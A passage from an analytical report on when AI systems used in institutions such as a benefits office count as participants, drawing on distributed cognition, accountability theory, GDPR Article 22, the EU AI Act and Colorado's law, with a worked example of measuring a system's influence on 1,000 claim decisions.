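# When AI systems count as participants in institutions and social processes

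## What participation and accountability mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work inside institutions that people used to do. They draft letters, summarise files, rank applicants and recommend outcomes, and some decide routine matters and carry out their decisions. An institution is a lasting arrangement of roles, rules and expectations that lets people act together, such as a benefits office, a court or a scientific journal. At what point does an AI system used in an institution become part of how the institution thinks and acts, rather than equipment its members use?

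Participation, in its loosest sense, means having a part in an institution's process that others must take into account. This definition leaves open what kind of part is enough. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what contributes to the thinking with who is accountable for the result. Cognitive scientists have studied for decades how thinking is spread across people and tools. Scholars of law and public administration have studied who is accountable for decisions, mostly without machines in mind.

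### Thinking spread across people and tools

In November 1980 the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, aboard a US Navy ship to study what the engine crew knew, spent most of a day on the navigation bridge. The navigation team caught his attention, and in 1984 he went back to sea to study navigation. Hutchins (1995) recounts in *Cognition in the Wild* that he at first meant to observe how individuals think in their ordinary surroundings. He saw how much it mattered that the team thought jointly only after his first period at sea.

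*Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes how a team works out a ship's position as it passes through San Diego harbour. Up to ten people repeat the same cycle about every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through an instrument that gives the direction of each in degrees. They call the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter sets each number on a protractor-like arm and draws it on the chart as a line, while another sailor measures the depth of the water. The navigator and an assistant supervise, interpret the chart and the logs, and give orders to the helmsman. Senior members may understand every job, but nobody is aware of everything happening at any one moment.

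The ship must lie somewhere on each line, so the lines should cross at its position, but in practice three lines form a small triangle. A large triangle means something went wrong between the landmark and the chart. Hutchins remarks in a later paper, *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, that the navigator's anxiety grows with the triangle's size.

No one person does the whole calculation. The sailor on the wing of the bridge only has to find a tower and read a scale. Observations like these led to the theory of distributed cognition. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, state its main principle, which is that an analyst should draw the boundary of a cognitive process around whatever elements work together to produce the result, wherever they are. The process may run across the members of a group, between people and material things, or through time, so that earlier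 work changes the nature of later work. For example, the people who surveyed the harbour and printed the chart did part of the calculation years before the ship arrived.

An equipment failure gives a closer view of what the tools contribute. A ship entering a narrow channel lost its main gyrocompass, and the team could no longer simply read off the true bearing of a landmark. It had to add up four quantities:

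true bearing = compass heading + deviation + magnetic variation + relative bearing of the landmark

Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation for the gap between magnetic and true north. The team left deviation out. It tried several versions of the three-term sum and worked through 38 lines of position before anyone noticed. Hutchins attributes the discovery to the plotter's hand movements. When the triangle came out too big, the plotter moved his plotting arm slightly clockwise at one landmark, then at a second, and on Hutchins's reading pictured the same movement at the third. Each shift would have shrunk the triangle. Moving the arm clockwise gives a larger number, so all three bearings were slightly too small, as they would be if a term were missing. Hutchins concedes that the last step, from three small shortfalls to the forgotten correction, was not visible, and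 his account of it is a reconstruction. The recordings do show the plotter exploring the error by moving a tool over a chart, after a long run of arithmetic had failed to expose it.

The ship's bridge is a shared cognitive environment, a setting in which several parties notice, remember, reason and decide through common records and tools. Other examples are a case file in a welfare office, a codebase and a meeting. An AI system whose output goes into the case file changes what the next reader notices, much as a misread bearing changes the triangle the plotter draws to fix the ship's position. The change may not be an improvement. Hutchins argues that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing their members, and in his computer simulations of communicating groups, more communication was not always better.

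By the test of distributed cognition, the chart, the compass and the intercom are all elements of the bridge's cognition, though nobody treats the compass as a member of the crew. In his review of Hutchins's book, the sociologist Bruno Latour argued that psychology exists to place thinking inside an individual mind that has consciousness and responsibility, and that Hutchins had taken these out of the individual mind. Latour welcomed this, but an institution has more reason to worry, because a claimant or a judge needs someone to address. Distributed cognition can establish that a system makes a difference to the thinking, but it doesn't settle who should answer for that difference.

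### Degrees of use, and why consciousness is not required

Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, applies distributed cognition to generative AI in organisations and notes that uses differ in degree. The most limited is a one-off drafting request, where someone asks for a paragraph, edits it and moves on. In a recurring advisory workflow, the AI produces outputs for case after case, and people come to arrange their own work around them. The most extensive is an agent that executes a delegated sequence, taking several steps without a person prompting each one. Finer scales of autonomy exist, but these degrees already differ in practice. If the summaries in a recurring workflow habitually omit the same kind of detail, the error affects every file they are used for rather than a single letter.

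Hill holds that AI takes part "functionally" in cognition when its outputs affect the representations (summaries, figures and descriptions) that people reason from when making a decision. The system does not have to understand the situation. Airline cockpits offer a simple precedent. Hollan and colleagues report that pilots rarely think of their speed as a number and instead judge it from the position of a needle on a round dial. Designers who replaced the dial with a digital tape unintentionally removed that cue. The replacement changed how pilots judged speed, even though neither instrument understands flying.

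*Cognitive Assemblages* (Grumbach, 2026), a review that starts from the same ship, makes a bolder claim than Hill's, describing learning algorithms as active agents of interpretation that participate in human thought. It argues that a model, unlike a chart, extracts patterns from data, and that its inferences feed back into the social processes that produced the data. This difference is real, but it concerns what the systems do and can be described without calling them agents. Hill's more modest claim has the advantage that someone could test it by comparing the decisions people reach with and without the system's output in the file.

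Affecting a decision is also different from being entitled to make it. Hill separates cognition, which is producing and using representations, from authority, which is permission to commit the organisation. Clerks, analysts and consultants have long shaped decisions they had no power to approve. An AI agent that issues decisions holds at most delegated authority, which is permission to act in another's name within stated limits. That permission comes from somebody's role or from a policy somebody approved beforehand.

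### An invented benefits office

Take an invented case. A benefits office handles 1,000 claims a month. Caseworkers read each file, decide whether the claimant qualifies and send a letter, and a claimant who disagrees can appeal to a tribunal. The office may use AI in four ways:

- (A) correcting the wording of letters;
- (B) summarising files for the caseworker;
- (C) scoring claims and recommending an outcome;
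- (D) deciding routine claims and sending the letters.

Use A is close to the one-off drafting request, even if the office makes it a thousand times a month, because the caseworker has decided the claim before the system receives the letter. Uses B and C are recurring advisory workflows, and in C the output may influence the decision enough to trigger legal duties. In use D, the system is an agent carrying out a delegated sequence of steps.

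Hill's main argument gives a reason to doubt that use B is more innocent than C, even though a summary recommends nothing. Suppose a note in one file explains that the claimant's March earnings include a one-off back payment. The system produces a summary that gives the March figure but omits the note. The caseworker reads the summary and refuses the claim for excess income, and a supervisor approves the refusal. The refusal is wrong even though every figure in the summary is correct. Hill uses the term "qualification attrition" for this kind of loss, in which an assumption, doubt or condition weakens or disappears as material passes from one stage to the next, so that the person who authorises the decision lacks the grounds for it. People who write briefings for their superiors cause the same loss, and Hill says the problem is older than AI, which adds volume and speed. His paper presents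 a theory with four propositions and no measurements, so an office cannot use it to estimate how often this will happen. It does explain why the caseworker's signature is poor evidence that the caseworker did the thinking behind the decision.

### Accountability and its three phases

When the claimant with the back payment appeals, the process that follows is accountability in a fairly strict sense. The word is used very loosely elsewhere. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of it. In everyday politics the word often means little more than good conduct.

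A narrower definition has worked better in public administration. Bovens set it out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), writing about the European Union, where critics complained of accountability deficits without agreeing on what was lacking. He defined accountability as a relation between two parties, which he called the actor and the forum. The actor must tell the forum what it did and defend it, the forum may question the actor and judge its conduct, and there may be consequences for the actor. The forum may be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or even a journalist. It need not be the party that gave the actor its task, as when officials appear before a court that did not hire them.

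The relation has three phases. In the information phase, the account-giver reports what it did and why. The benefits office sends the tribunal the file and its reasons for refusing the claim. In the debate phase, the forum tests the account. The tribunal asks why nobody considered the note about the back payment, and the office has to answer that question. In the judgment phase, the forum reaches a conclusion, and consequences may follow. Cranefield and Oren list the remedies that people expect when a public service fails: correcting the error, compensating for harm, sanctioning those responsible, and changing procedures so that the failure does not recur.

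Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition of accountability. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens requires more, because he thinks the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He prefers the wider word "consequences", though, because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. He also allows the consequence to come from someone other than the forum, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. The dispute matters more for software than it did for officials, because a language model can produce reasons on request and reply to follow-up questions, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for a model to face a consequence.

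Bovens also distinguishes accountability from participation. The European Commission had proposed to improve accountability by involving more interest groups in making policy. He replied that this confuses the two, because participants contribute before a decision and those held accountable explain themselves after it. He was writing about consultations, but the distinction also applies to AI systems. So any claim that a participant must also be accountable, or that something that cannot be accountable did not participate, needs an argument.

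### Responsibility, liability and auditability

Three neighbouring terms often stand in for accountability, and each leaves part of it out.

Responsibility can be forward-looking, meaning a duty to see to a task, such as the caseworker's duty to check earnings, or backward-looking, meaning a link between someone's conduct and an outcome. Neither sense requires a forum. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick in which a passenger who leaves a bus seat empty may be responsible for the marriage of the two people who then sit side by side, though no one will call the passenger to account for it.

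Liability is exposure to legal consequences under rules that apply regardless of a person's rank or role. It does not require the liable party to explain its conduct. For example, an office that settles a lawsuit may pay in full without ever saying why it refused the claim.

A process is auditable if it leaves records from which someone outside it can reconstruct and check what happened. Good records make an account much easier to test, but an institution can have them without being accountable. If the benefits office stores every score that its system produces under use C, an outsider could retrace the month's recommendations, but the office isn't accountable for them if nobody has the right to demand an explanation. Bovens makes the same point about open government, which provides forums with material but does not oblige any of them to examine it. Accountability can also exist without good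 records, since a caseworker who kept no notes still has to face the tribunal, but will have a poor account to give.

### Four views of participation

People who accept all these definitions can still disagree about which of the office's four uses make the system a participant. One view is that the system participates whenever its output changes what the office decides, no matter who signs the letter. Another is that only people participate, and that even an influential system is a tool of those who built it, bought it or relied on it. A third is that a system becomes a participant when others in the institution treat it as one and adjust their own conduct to it. The most demanding view is that only a party that can answer for its part, by explaining it, taking questions about it and bearing the consequences, can participate fully.

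## The view that an AI system counts when it changes decisions

Influence is the criterion, of the four, that depends least on answering philosophical questions. An investigator can test whether a scoring system influences a benefits office by comparing the office's decisions with and without the scores. The investigator does not have to establish that the system understands hardship, has intentions or is conscious, and the same test would apply to a system built ten years from now on quite different principles.

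The criterion also matches what affected people care about. The claimant lost her benefit because the summary left out her back payment. She wants to know whether the office would have paid her if the summary had included it, and who can correct the mistake. She doesn't care whether the software deserves to be called a colleague.

Taken literally, though, the view counts too many things as participants. A paper form with no box for one-off payments also changes decisions, and so does the compass on Hutchins's ship. A defender can accept that forms and compasses participate, which sets a very low bar for participation, or can restrict the view to outputs about a particular case that make more than a trivial difference. Lawmakers have mostly taken the second course. To settle which systems create duties for the people who build and use them, they had to state how much influence is enough. This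 report uses "material influence" to mean an effect on a decision that is large enough to trigger such duties. The laws place these duties on people and organisations, and none makes the system itself a participant.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The oldest of these tests is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or finances. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

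In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for the information behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret and said that its clients, the lenders, made the actual decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

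The judges found a decision one step earlier, at the agency, where software alone produced the score, so they did not need to stretch the word "solely". They were worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation, the agency would not have to explain it because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score was produced.

It is less certain how far the ruling applies to use C, where the benefits office scores claims and a caseworker decides. SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations, while the office holds both the score and the file, so the gap that concerned the Court is smaller. A claimant could still argue that the score is the decision if caseworkers refuse nearly everyone who scores badly, but the Court set no percentage for "strongly". Its test also concerns whether the decision-maker relies on the score,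 which is different from whether the score changes the decision. A bank that always follows the score draws on it strongly even if its own analysts would have refused the same people without it.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, reports that the member states' first compromise text appears to drop the structural changes to the article. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised text specifies in a recital that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. On 24 November,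 the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted that negotiations on a final text can begin only once the European Parliament adopts its own position. The existing wording applies until the institutions agree.

### The AI Act and its four exemptions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists uses that make a system high-risk, then exempts some systems from that category because they barely affect decisions. The list, in Annex III, covers eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, and includes evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits. High-risk systems remain legal but must meet requirements such as human oversight.

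Article 6(3) allows a provider, the party that develops and supplies a system, to exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must show that the system is intended for at least one of four kinds of task:

- performing "a narrow procedural task", such as spotting duplicate documents;
- improving "the result of a previously completed human activity", such as polishing a text that someone has already drafted;
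- detecting "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", such as anomalies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a proper human review takes place;
- performing "a preparatory task to an assessment", such as indexing files.

A system that profiles people cannot use any of these exemptions.

The examples of duplicates, polished texts, grading and indexing come from a recital to the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, builds on them and also uses the recital's description of material influence as "an impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making". The Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, although the provider makes the initial assessment itself.

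According to the European Commission, putting a person in the process does not take an AI system off the high-risk list, because it does not change what the system is for. Human involvement can help a provider show that a task really is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work, but a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring it. This fits the influence view well, since a person who signs whatever the system proposes does not reduce the system's influence.

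The draft treats tools that make recommendations as high-risk. A tool that gives a benefits caseworker the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines can count as preparatory, because it neither analyses nor evaluates the case. A tool designed to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not qualify, because the Commission considers its role decisive. The exemption for detecting patterns is more permissive than the others. It allows a system to compare a completed assessment with earlier ones and flag a discrepancy, which may lead a second person to reverse the original decision after a proper review.

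The European Commission treats linked components as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, even if some of them would be exempt alone. It treats AI agents the same way if they coordinate through linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose. A procedural component can still be exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not supply outputs that materially influence the examination of a case.

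This rule is useful for more than preventing evasion. Suppose the benefits office uses one tool to sort documents and another to summarise them, and both bury the note about the back payment. If the office removed only one tool, the caseworker would still miss the note. Testing one tool at a time would therefore suggest that neither had any influence, even though together they caused the claimant to lose her benefit.

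The AI Act still reflects the influence view only imperfectly, because it classifies a system before use, according to what the provider intends. A system that its provider sells for scoring benefit claims is high-risk even if every caseworker ignores it. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), an article for employers, describes actual influence on decisions as the key consideration in the draft. That reading fits the reasoning behind the exemptions better than it fits the starting point for classification, which the Commission describes as intended purpose alone.

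A regulator can at least check a provider's intention against its sales material. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A line in the terms of service excluding such uses is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. A benefits office that repurposed a general assistant to score claimants could itself acquire a provider's duties.

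The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Legal 500's article still called them a draft on 12 November 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, from a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and has promised a final version by the end of the year. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a separate amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules the guidelines interpret to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

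### Colorado's two-part test

Colorado comes closest to writing the influence view into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services and benefits. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The output of a system "materially influences" such a decision if it meets both parts of a definition:

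1. the output is "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision", which means that its part is more than negligible;
2. the output "affects the outcome of a consequential decision", including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying "or otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made".

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

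This wording replaced the "substantial factor" test in the state's 2024 law, under which a factor had to assist in making the decision and be "capable of altering" its outcome. The change from capability to effect matters because a score that caseworkers received but never heeded could have met the "capable of altering" condition. Under the new wording, somebody may need evidence that the score did change an outcome. The second part of the new wording is ambiguous because it refers first to the outcome of the decision and then to how people make it. Supplying a score that caseworkers routinely consult would be enough on a loose reading, while a strict reading would require that some claimants received a different answer as a result.

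The state's attorney general may adopt rules to clarify the definition, with presumptions, illustrative examples and "objective indicators". By 1 January 2027, the attorney general must adopt rules on the information people receive after an unfavourable decision and on their rights to correct data and obtain human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which gives the people affected no new right to sue.

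Colorado's disclosure duties for AI systems depend on the systems' influence on decisions. The Colorado General Assembly requires the deployer, the party using the system, to give notice that a covered system will play a part in a decision. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has thirty days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. To describe that role honestly, the deployer needs some idea of how much difference the system makes.

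### Measuring influence on 1,000 files

The invented benefits office could test whether the system changes decisions. For use C, it has comparable officers decide one month's 1,000 files twice, once with the system's recommendation hidden and once with it shown. A different officer makes each decision on a file, because an officer who saw the same file twice might remember the first answer. The office assigns files at random so that the stricter officers do not all end up in one group. The results are as follows.

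| | Granted, recommendation shown | Denied, recommendation shown | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Granted, recommendation hidden | 750 | 70 | 820 |
| Denied, recommendation hidden | 20 | 160 | 180 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

A manager who looked only at the totals would see denials rise from 180 to 230 and conclude that the system had affected 50 claims. But 90 claims had a different outcome. Seventy grants became denials and 20 denials became grants, and the net figure is what remains after these partly cancel:

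net change = 70 − 20 = 50

outcomes that differ = 70 + 20 = 90

Totals can hide changed decisions that cancel out. If 70 grants had become denials and 70 denials had become grants, the office would have denied 180 claims both times, and the totals would have shown no effect although 140 outcomes differed. The people who lost their benefit would still be worse off, even though an equal number gained one.

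It would be a mistake to blame all 90 differences on the system, however. Officers disagree without any help from software. Suppose the office also has two officers decide the same 1,000 files with no recommendation, and they differ on 40. An officer who saw the recommendations would presumably have differed from an unaided colleague on about 40 files anyway. Ordinary disagreement can therefore account for at most about 40 of the 90 differences, and the recommendation must have changed the outcome in the rest:

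outcomes changed by the recommendation ≥ 90 − 40 = 50

This figure is a minimum, because the recommendation may also have removed some disagreements by leading an officer to give the same answer as her colleague when she would otherwise have decided differently. The 90 visible differences don't include those changes. If the recommendation removed all 40 of the expected disagreements, then it would also have caused all 90 visible differences, for a total of 130 changed outcomes. So the office can say that the system changed between about 50 and 130 outcomes.

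The minimum of 50 equals the net change only by coincidence. In the variant with 70 changes in each direction, the net change is zero, but subtracting the baseline still leaves at least 100 changed outcomes. If the two unaided officers had differed on 85 files rather than 40, the minimum in the original case would have been 5, and ordinary inconsistency might have explained most of the apparent influence.

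The direction of the changes also helps show the system's effect. Two equally strict officers should split their 40 disagreements about evenly, with 20 in each direction. The 20 denials that became grants are therefore what one would expect without the system, but the 70 grants that became denials are 50 more than expected. On this evidence, the system mainly makes the office stricter, and roughly 50 of the 230 denials, more than a fifth, would not have occurred without it. Those 50 denials are 5 per cent of all files. Colorado's definition has no numerical threshold, and if the attorney general adopts objective indicators, the choice between measuring the effect against denials or against all files could matter as much as the percentage.

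The share of cases in which officers follow the recommendation is simpler to measure, but it would be a poor guide to whether the system changes decisions. Officers might agree with the system on 950 files out of 1,000 mostly because the files were easy and anyone would have decided them the same way. The phrase "draws strongly" invites the use of agreement rates as evidence, since people who rely on a score tend to follow it. But Colorado's second condition, read strictly, requires comparing decisions made with the system to those made without it.

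A careful office would report the experiment's limits with its result. The experiment cannot show whether a particular claimant is one of the 50, because the 70 new denials mix the system's effect with ordinary disagreement. It also cannot show which decisions were right. Some of the new denials may be correct decisions that unaided officers missed, and only a check against the full evidence would settle that. Hill observed that people come to arrange their own work around a system's recurring outputs. After two years of recommendations, officers who decide without them may still have picked up their habits, in which case their decisions would no longer show how the office worked before the system. The best time for the test is before the system goes live, with a group of officers kept away from it for later comparison.

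### Influence without a recommendation

The main objection to this view is that much of a decision may be settled before anyone makes a recommendation. Whoever chooses what a caseworker reads has much control over what she concludes. The summary in the back-payment case contained no recommendation, yet it caused the refusal. A test based on recommendations would classify a system that writes such summaries as a harmless aid.

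Colorado's law is open to this objection. It excludes tools used only to summarise, translate, sort or otherwise prepare information for a person to review in administrative work. It also excludes systems that summarise for human review and produce no score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. A lawyer might argue that when a summary leaves out a note, it implies an inference that the note is unimportant. The more natural reading is that the exclusions depend on the kind of output, whatever its effect. An office could then have proof that its summaries changed outcomes and still not have to notify claimants about them.

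The European Commission takes selection more seriously. Under its draft, a system that labels material "useful" or "less useful" makes a value judgement about the evidence, and so does more than a narrow procedural task. In the draft's example, software in a visa office may scan documents, file them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it ranks documents in a way that evaluates them, filters them out, hides them or suggests next steps. A summary that keeps the March earnings and drops the back payment in effect sorts the file into useful and less useful material, even though it displays no labels. The draft's account of preparatory tasks supports this reading, since it allows general information that helps with the decision but excludes an evaluation of the concrete case.

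A defender of the influence view can reply that the objection applies to laws that cover only recommendations, not to the view itself. Under the view, summaries count if they change decisions, and the comparison on 1,000 files can test whether they do. The office can give one set of officers the summaries and another the full files, count the outcomes that differ, and subtract the baseline as before.

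I think this reply works, but the test becomes harder to run.

Omissions of this kind can do serious harm even if they are rare. Suppose that 12 of the 1,000 files contain a note that reverses the obvious answer, and that nine of those claimants lose their benefit because of the summaries. The summaries would then change the outcome for three in four people with such a note, but an average over the whole caseload would not distinguish these nine cases from the 40 on which officers disagree anyway. The office would have to test files with qualifying notes separately, which requires it to suspect the problem first.

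The right comparison is also less clear for a summary than for a recommendation. An officer who isn't shown the recommendation still has the same file and the same task, but one who isn't shown the summary has perhaps sixty pages to read and no extra time. The summaries might change 60 outcomes compared with a careful reading of the whole file, 30 compared with a hurried reading, and 15 compared with summaries written by a colleague. All three figures could be correct, because each uses a different comparison. A manager deciding whether to buy the system may want the comparison with current practice, while a claimant can fairly insist on the comparison with a careful reading, if that is what the office owes her. The influence view therefore doesn't need a theory of machine minds, but it still needs a judgement about how a proper decision would have been made.

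### Sorting the four uses

The three laws classify the office's uses differently, most of all for summaries. In the Colorado column, the office is assumed to be a "person doing business in Colorado", as the law requires of a deployer.

| Use | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act, on the Commission's draft reading | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correcting letters | Outside | Exempt, as refinement of finished work | Outside, as clerical |
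| B: summarising files | Probably outside while a caseworker decides | Doubtful if the summary selects or weighs evidence | Outside if the tool only summarises |
| C: scoring and recommending | Arguably inside if caseworkers draw strongly on the score | High-risk | Inside if the output affects outcomes |
| D: deciding routine claims | Inside, subject to the exceptions | High-risk | Inside |

Use A fails the influence test because it comes after the decision, but only if the system keeps to its task. The European Commission adds that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. A correction that left out the deadline for an appeal could do that.

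On the figures above, Use C counts because it changes at least 50 outcomes. It would probably be high-risk under the AI Act for two separate reasons. It produces a recommendation, and scoring a claimant's economic situation is likely to amount to profiling. Use B counts if a comparison shows that its summaries change decisions. The office cannot rule this out just because the summaries contain no advice.

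Use D is harder for the influence view than it first appears. Suppose the routine claims are so clear that any officer would decide them as the system does. A comparison would then show no changed outcomes, and the system would appear to have no influence even if it had decided every claim. Article 22 avoids this result because it considers how the decision was made, and Colorado's phrase about altering how people make a decision can avoid it too. A defender of the influence view can do the same by counting a system when it either changes an outcome or produces one. The system in use D then counts even in a month when human officers would have decided every claim the same way.

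## The view that only people participate

On the influence view, the system in use D counts as a participant because it produces decisions. Those who hold that only people participate deny this, no matter how many claims the system decides or how well. The philosopher Susienka argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even when the system always reaches the same conclusion as an expert. On her account, a judge or doctor owes the person concerned a decision by someone who bears its moral weight. It is an open question whether a caseworker owes a claimant the same, though a refused benefit can lead to someone losing their home.

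Schmitz and Bryson (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, but they argue from what makes a public office legitimate rather than from dignity.

### From legitimacy to penalties

Following the sociologist Max Weber, Schmitz and Bryson hold that citizens can accept the power of unelected officials if the officials faithfully carry out what the elected legislature decided and others can see that they do. Hierarchy and written procedure serve both purposes. In the benefits office, a caseworker answers to a supervisor, the supervisor to the head of the office, and the head to a minister whom voters can remove. If the chain breaks anywhere, part of the office's power is no longer accountable to anyone.

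Officials also have interests and convictions of their own, so something has to keep them to their duties. Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain in which officials accept limits on their discretion in return for secure jobs and little personal blame as long as they follow the rules. The bargain works because officials value their rank, income and limited time, so the prospect of demotion, dismissal or prison affects what they do. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that anyone who takes part in a structure of responsibility must respond reliably to penalties. Consciousness matters to this argument only because it is one reason humans respond to penalties.

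Digital systems fail the test because, although an engineer can build one that reacts to rewards and penalties, a developer, an operator or an intruder can just as easily switch the reaction off or erase the memory it depends on. Schmitz and Bryson add that nobody can guarantee that a system keeps the same identity over time, so the system penalized may not be the one that made the mistake. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders had proposed censuring artificial agents by modifying, isolating or deleting them. Schmitz and Bryson compare this to swatting a fly, which nobody would call holding the fly responsible.

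Schmitz and Bryson also reject calling the system a tool. A tool in their sense has a definite purpose and gets its meaning from the person who applies it to a problem. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, an agent takes steps that nobody applied it to, and many users trust its outputs indiscriminately. They place AI in a third category, the institution's own structure, which every bureaucracy already has. Procedures, hierarchies and records change what an official can do, but nobody puts a procedure on trial. An official may cite a system's output to justify a decision, as she might cite a rule, but people in the office remain responsible for it. On this view, AI has much the same place as the chart and the compass on Hutchins's ship.

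*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) traces the legitimacy of public offices to public faith in the expertise of agencies rather than to answerability. If expertise were all that mattered, a system that decided claims more accurately than caseworkers would make the office more legitimate, whether or not the system responded to penalties. But even a very accurate office makes mistakes, and the claimant with the back payment then needs someone obliged to reconsider her case.

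### Ethics sinks

A responsibility gap exists when harm occurs and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people overlook because they have mistakenly treated something as a moral agent. Since the system seems responsible, nobody looks for a responsible person.

Suppose the tribunal asks why the office refused the claim with the back payment. The caseworker replies that the summary left out the note. The supervisor points to the caseworker's signature, the manager blames the vendor, and the vendor says language models are unpredictable. If the tribunal accepts that the AI made a mistake and stops there, it has blamed the AI, which is the only one of them that loses nothing by being blamed. An essay on AIhub similarly argues that calling a system's functional independence "moral agency" gives people a way to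 deflect responsibility.

Schmitz and Bryson call ethics sinks design choices because people could have decided otherwise at each point. People chose to buy a summariser that keeps no record of what it left out, to set a workload that left the caseworker no time to open the file, and to sign a contract that gave the office no access to the vendor's tests. Good records are possible with digital systems, though not guaranteed. Schmitz and Bryson also worry that the belief that AI is opaque could be self-fulfilling, since officials who think records are impossible won't ask for them when they buy a system.

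Whether an office is negligent for creating an ethics sink depends on whether it could have avoided creating one. A small office that buys from a few global providers may have little say in how a model works, and Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge this dependence. The office can still decide not to use the model on claims.

### Three conditions for the benefits office

Schmitz and Bryson propose three conditions for integrating AI legitimately:

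1. People maintain clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that the system affects.
2. People can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate where they use them.
3. The organisation introduces AI only where it does not inhibit legitimacy or stewardship, which is the long-term stability that a civil service provides for the public and for the rest of government.

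The word "just" makes the first condition harder to meet. Schmitz and Bryson borrow from the researcher Madeleine Elish the idea of a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a machine she could not control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. She can be punished but has no real discretion. Use A, correcting letters, raises no difficulty, because the caseworker has already decided the claim. In use B she may have five minutes for a file that takes an hour to read. Blaming her alone for a bad summary would be clear but unjust, so responsibility has to extend to the manager who chose the tool and set the pace. The same applies to use C if caseworkers must justify every departure from the system's recommendation but never have to justify following it. Use D has no caseworker, so a named official must be responsible for the definition of a routine claim and have the power to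 suspend the system.

Checking is easiest in use A, where the caseworker can compare the letter before and after. In use B, someone has to open the file to find out what a summary has left out, such as the note about the back payment. In use C, a caseworker can check a recommendation that cites the claimant's earnings and the relevant rule. She cannot check a bare score of 62 in an individual case, although the office could still test the scores on a large batch of files. For use D, staff can decide a sample of the claims again. Appeals alone would miss wrongful payments, because the people who receive them do not appeal.

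Use A hardly affects the third condition. Use B gives every caseworker the same selection from a file, and use C can shift policy without anyone intending it. In the experiment with 1,000 files, the recommendations caused roughly 50 of the 230 denials. Unless the law required those denials, the office became stricter without a legislature deciding that it should, which would damage its legitimacy even if a person signed every letter. Use D may apply the law more evenly than people do, which helps legitimacy, but it leaves fewer staff to notice when a rule produces bad results.

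The framework can therefore permit even use D, as long as people set the policy, check the results and remain able to run the office. On this view, an office could integrate AI well without the system becoming a participant.

### What acting together requires

Philosophers of action have a separate argument for excluding AI systems, based on what it means to do something together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act together, which Searle attributes to their intentions.

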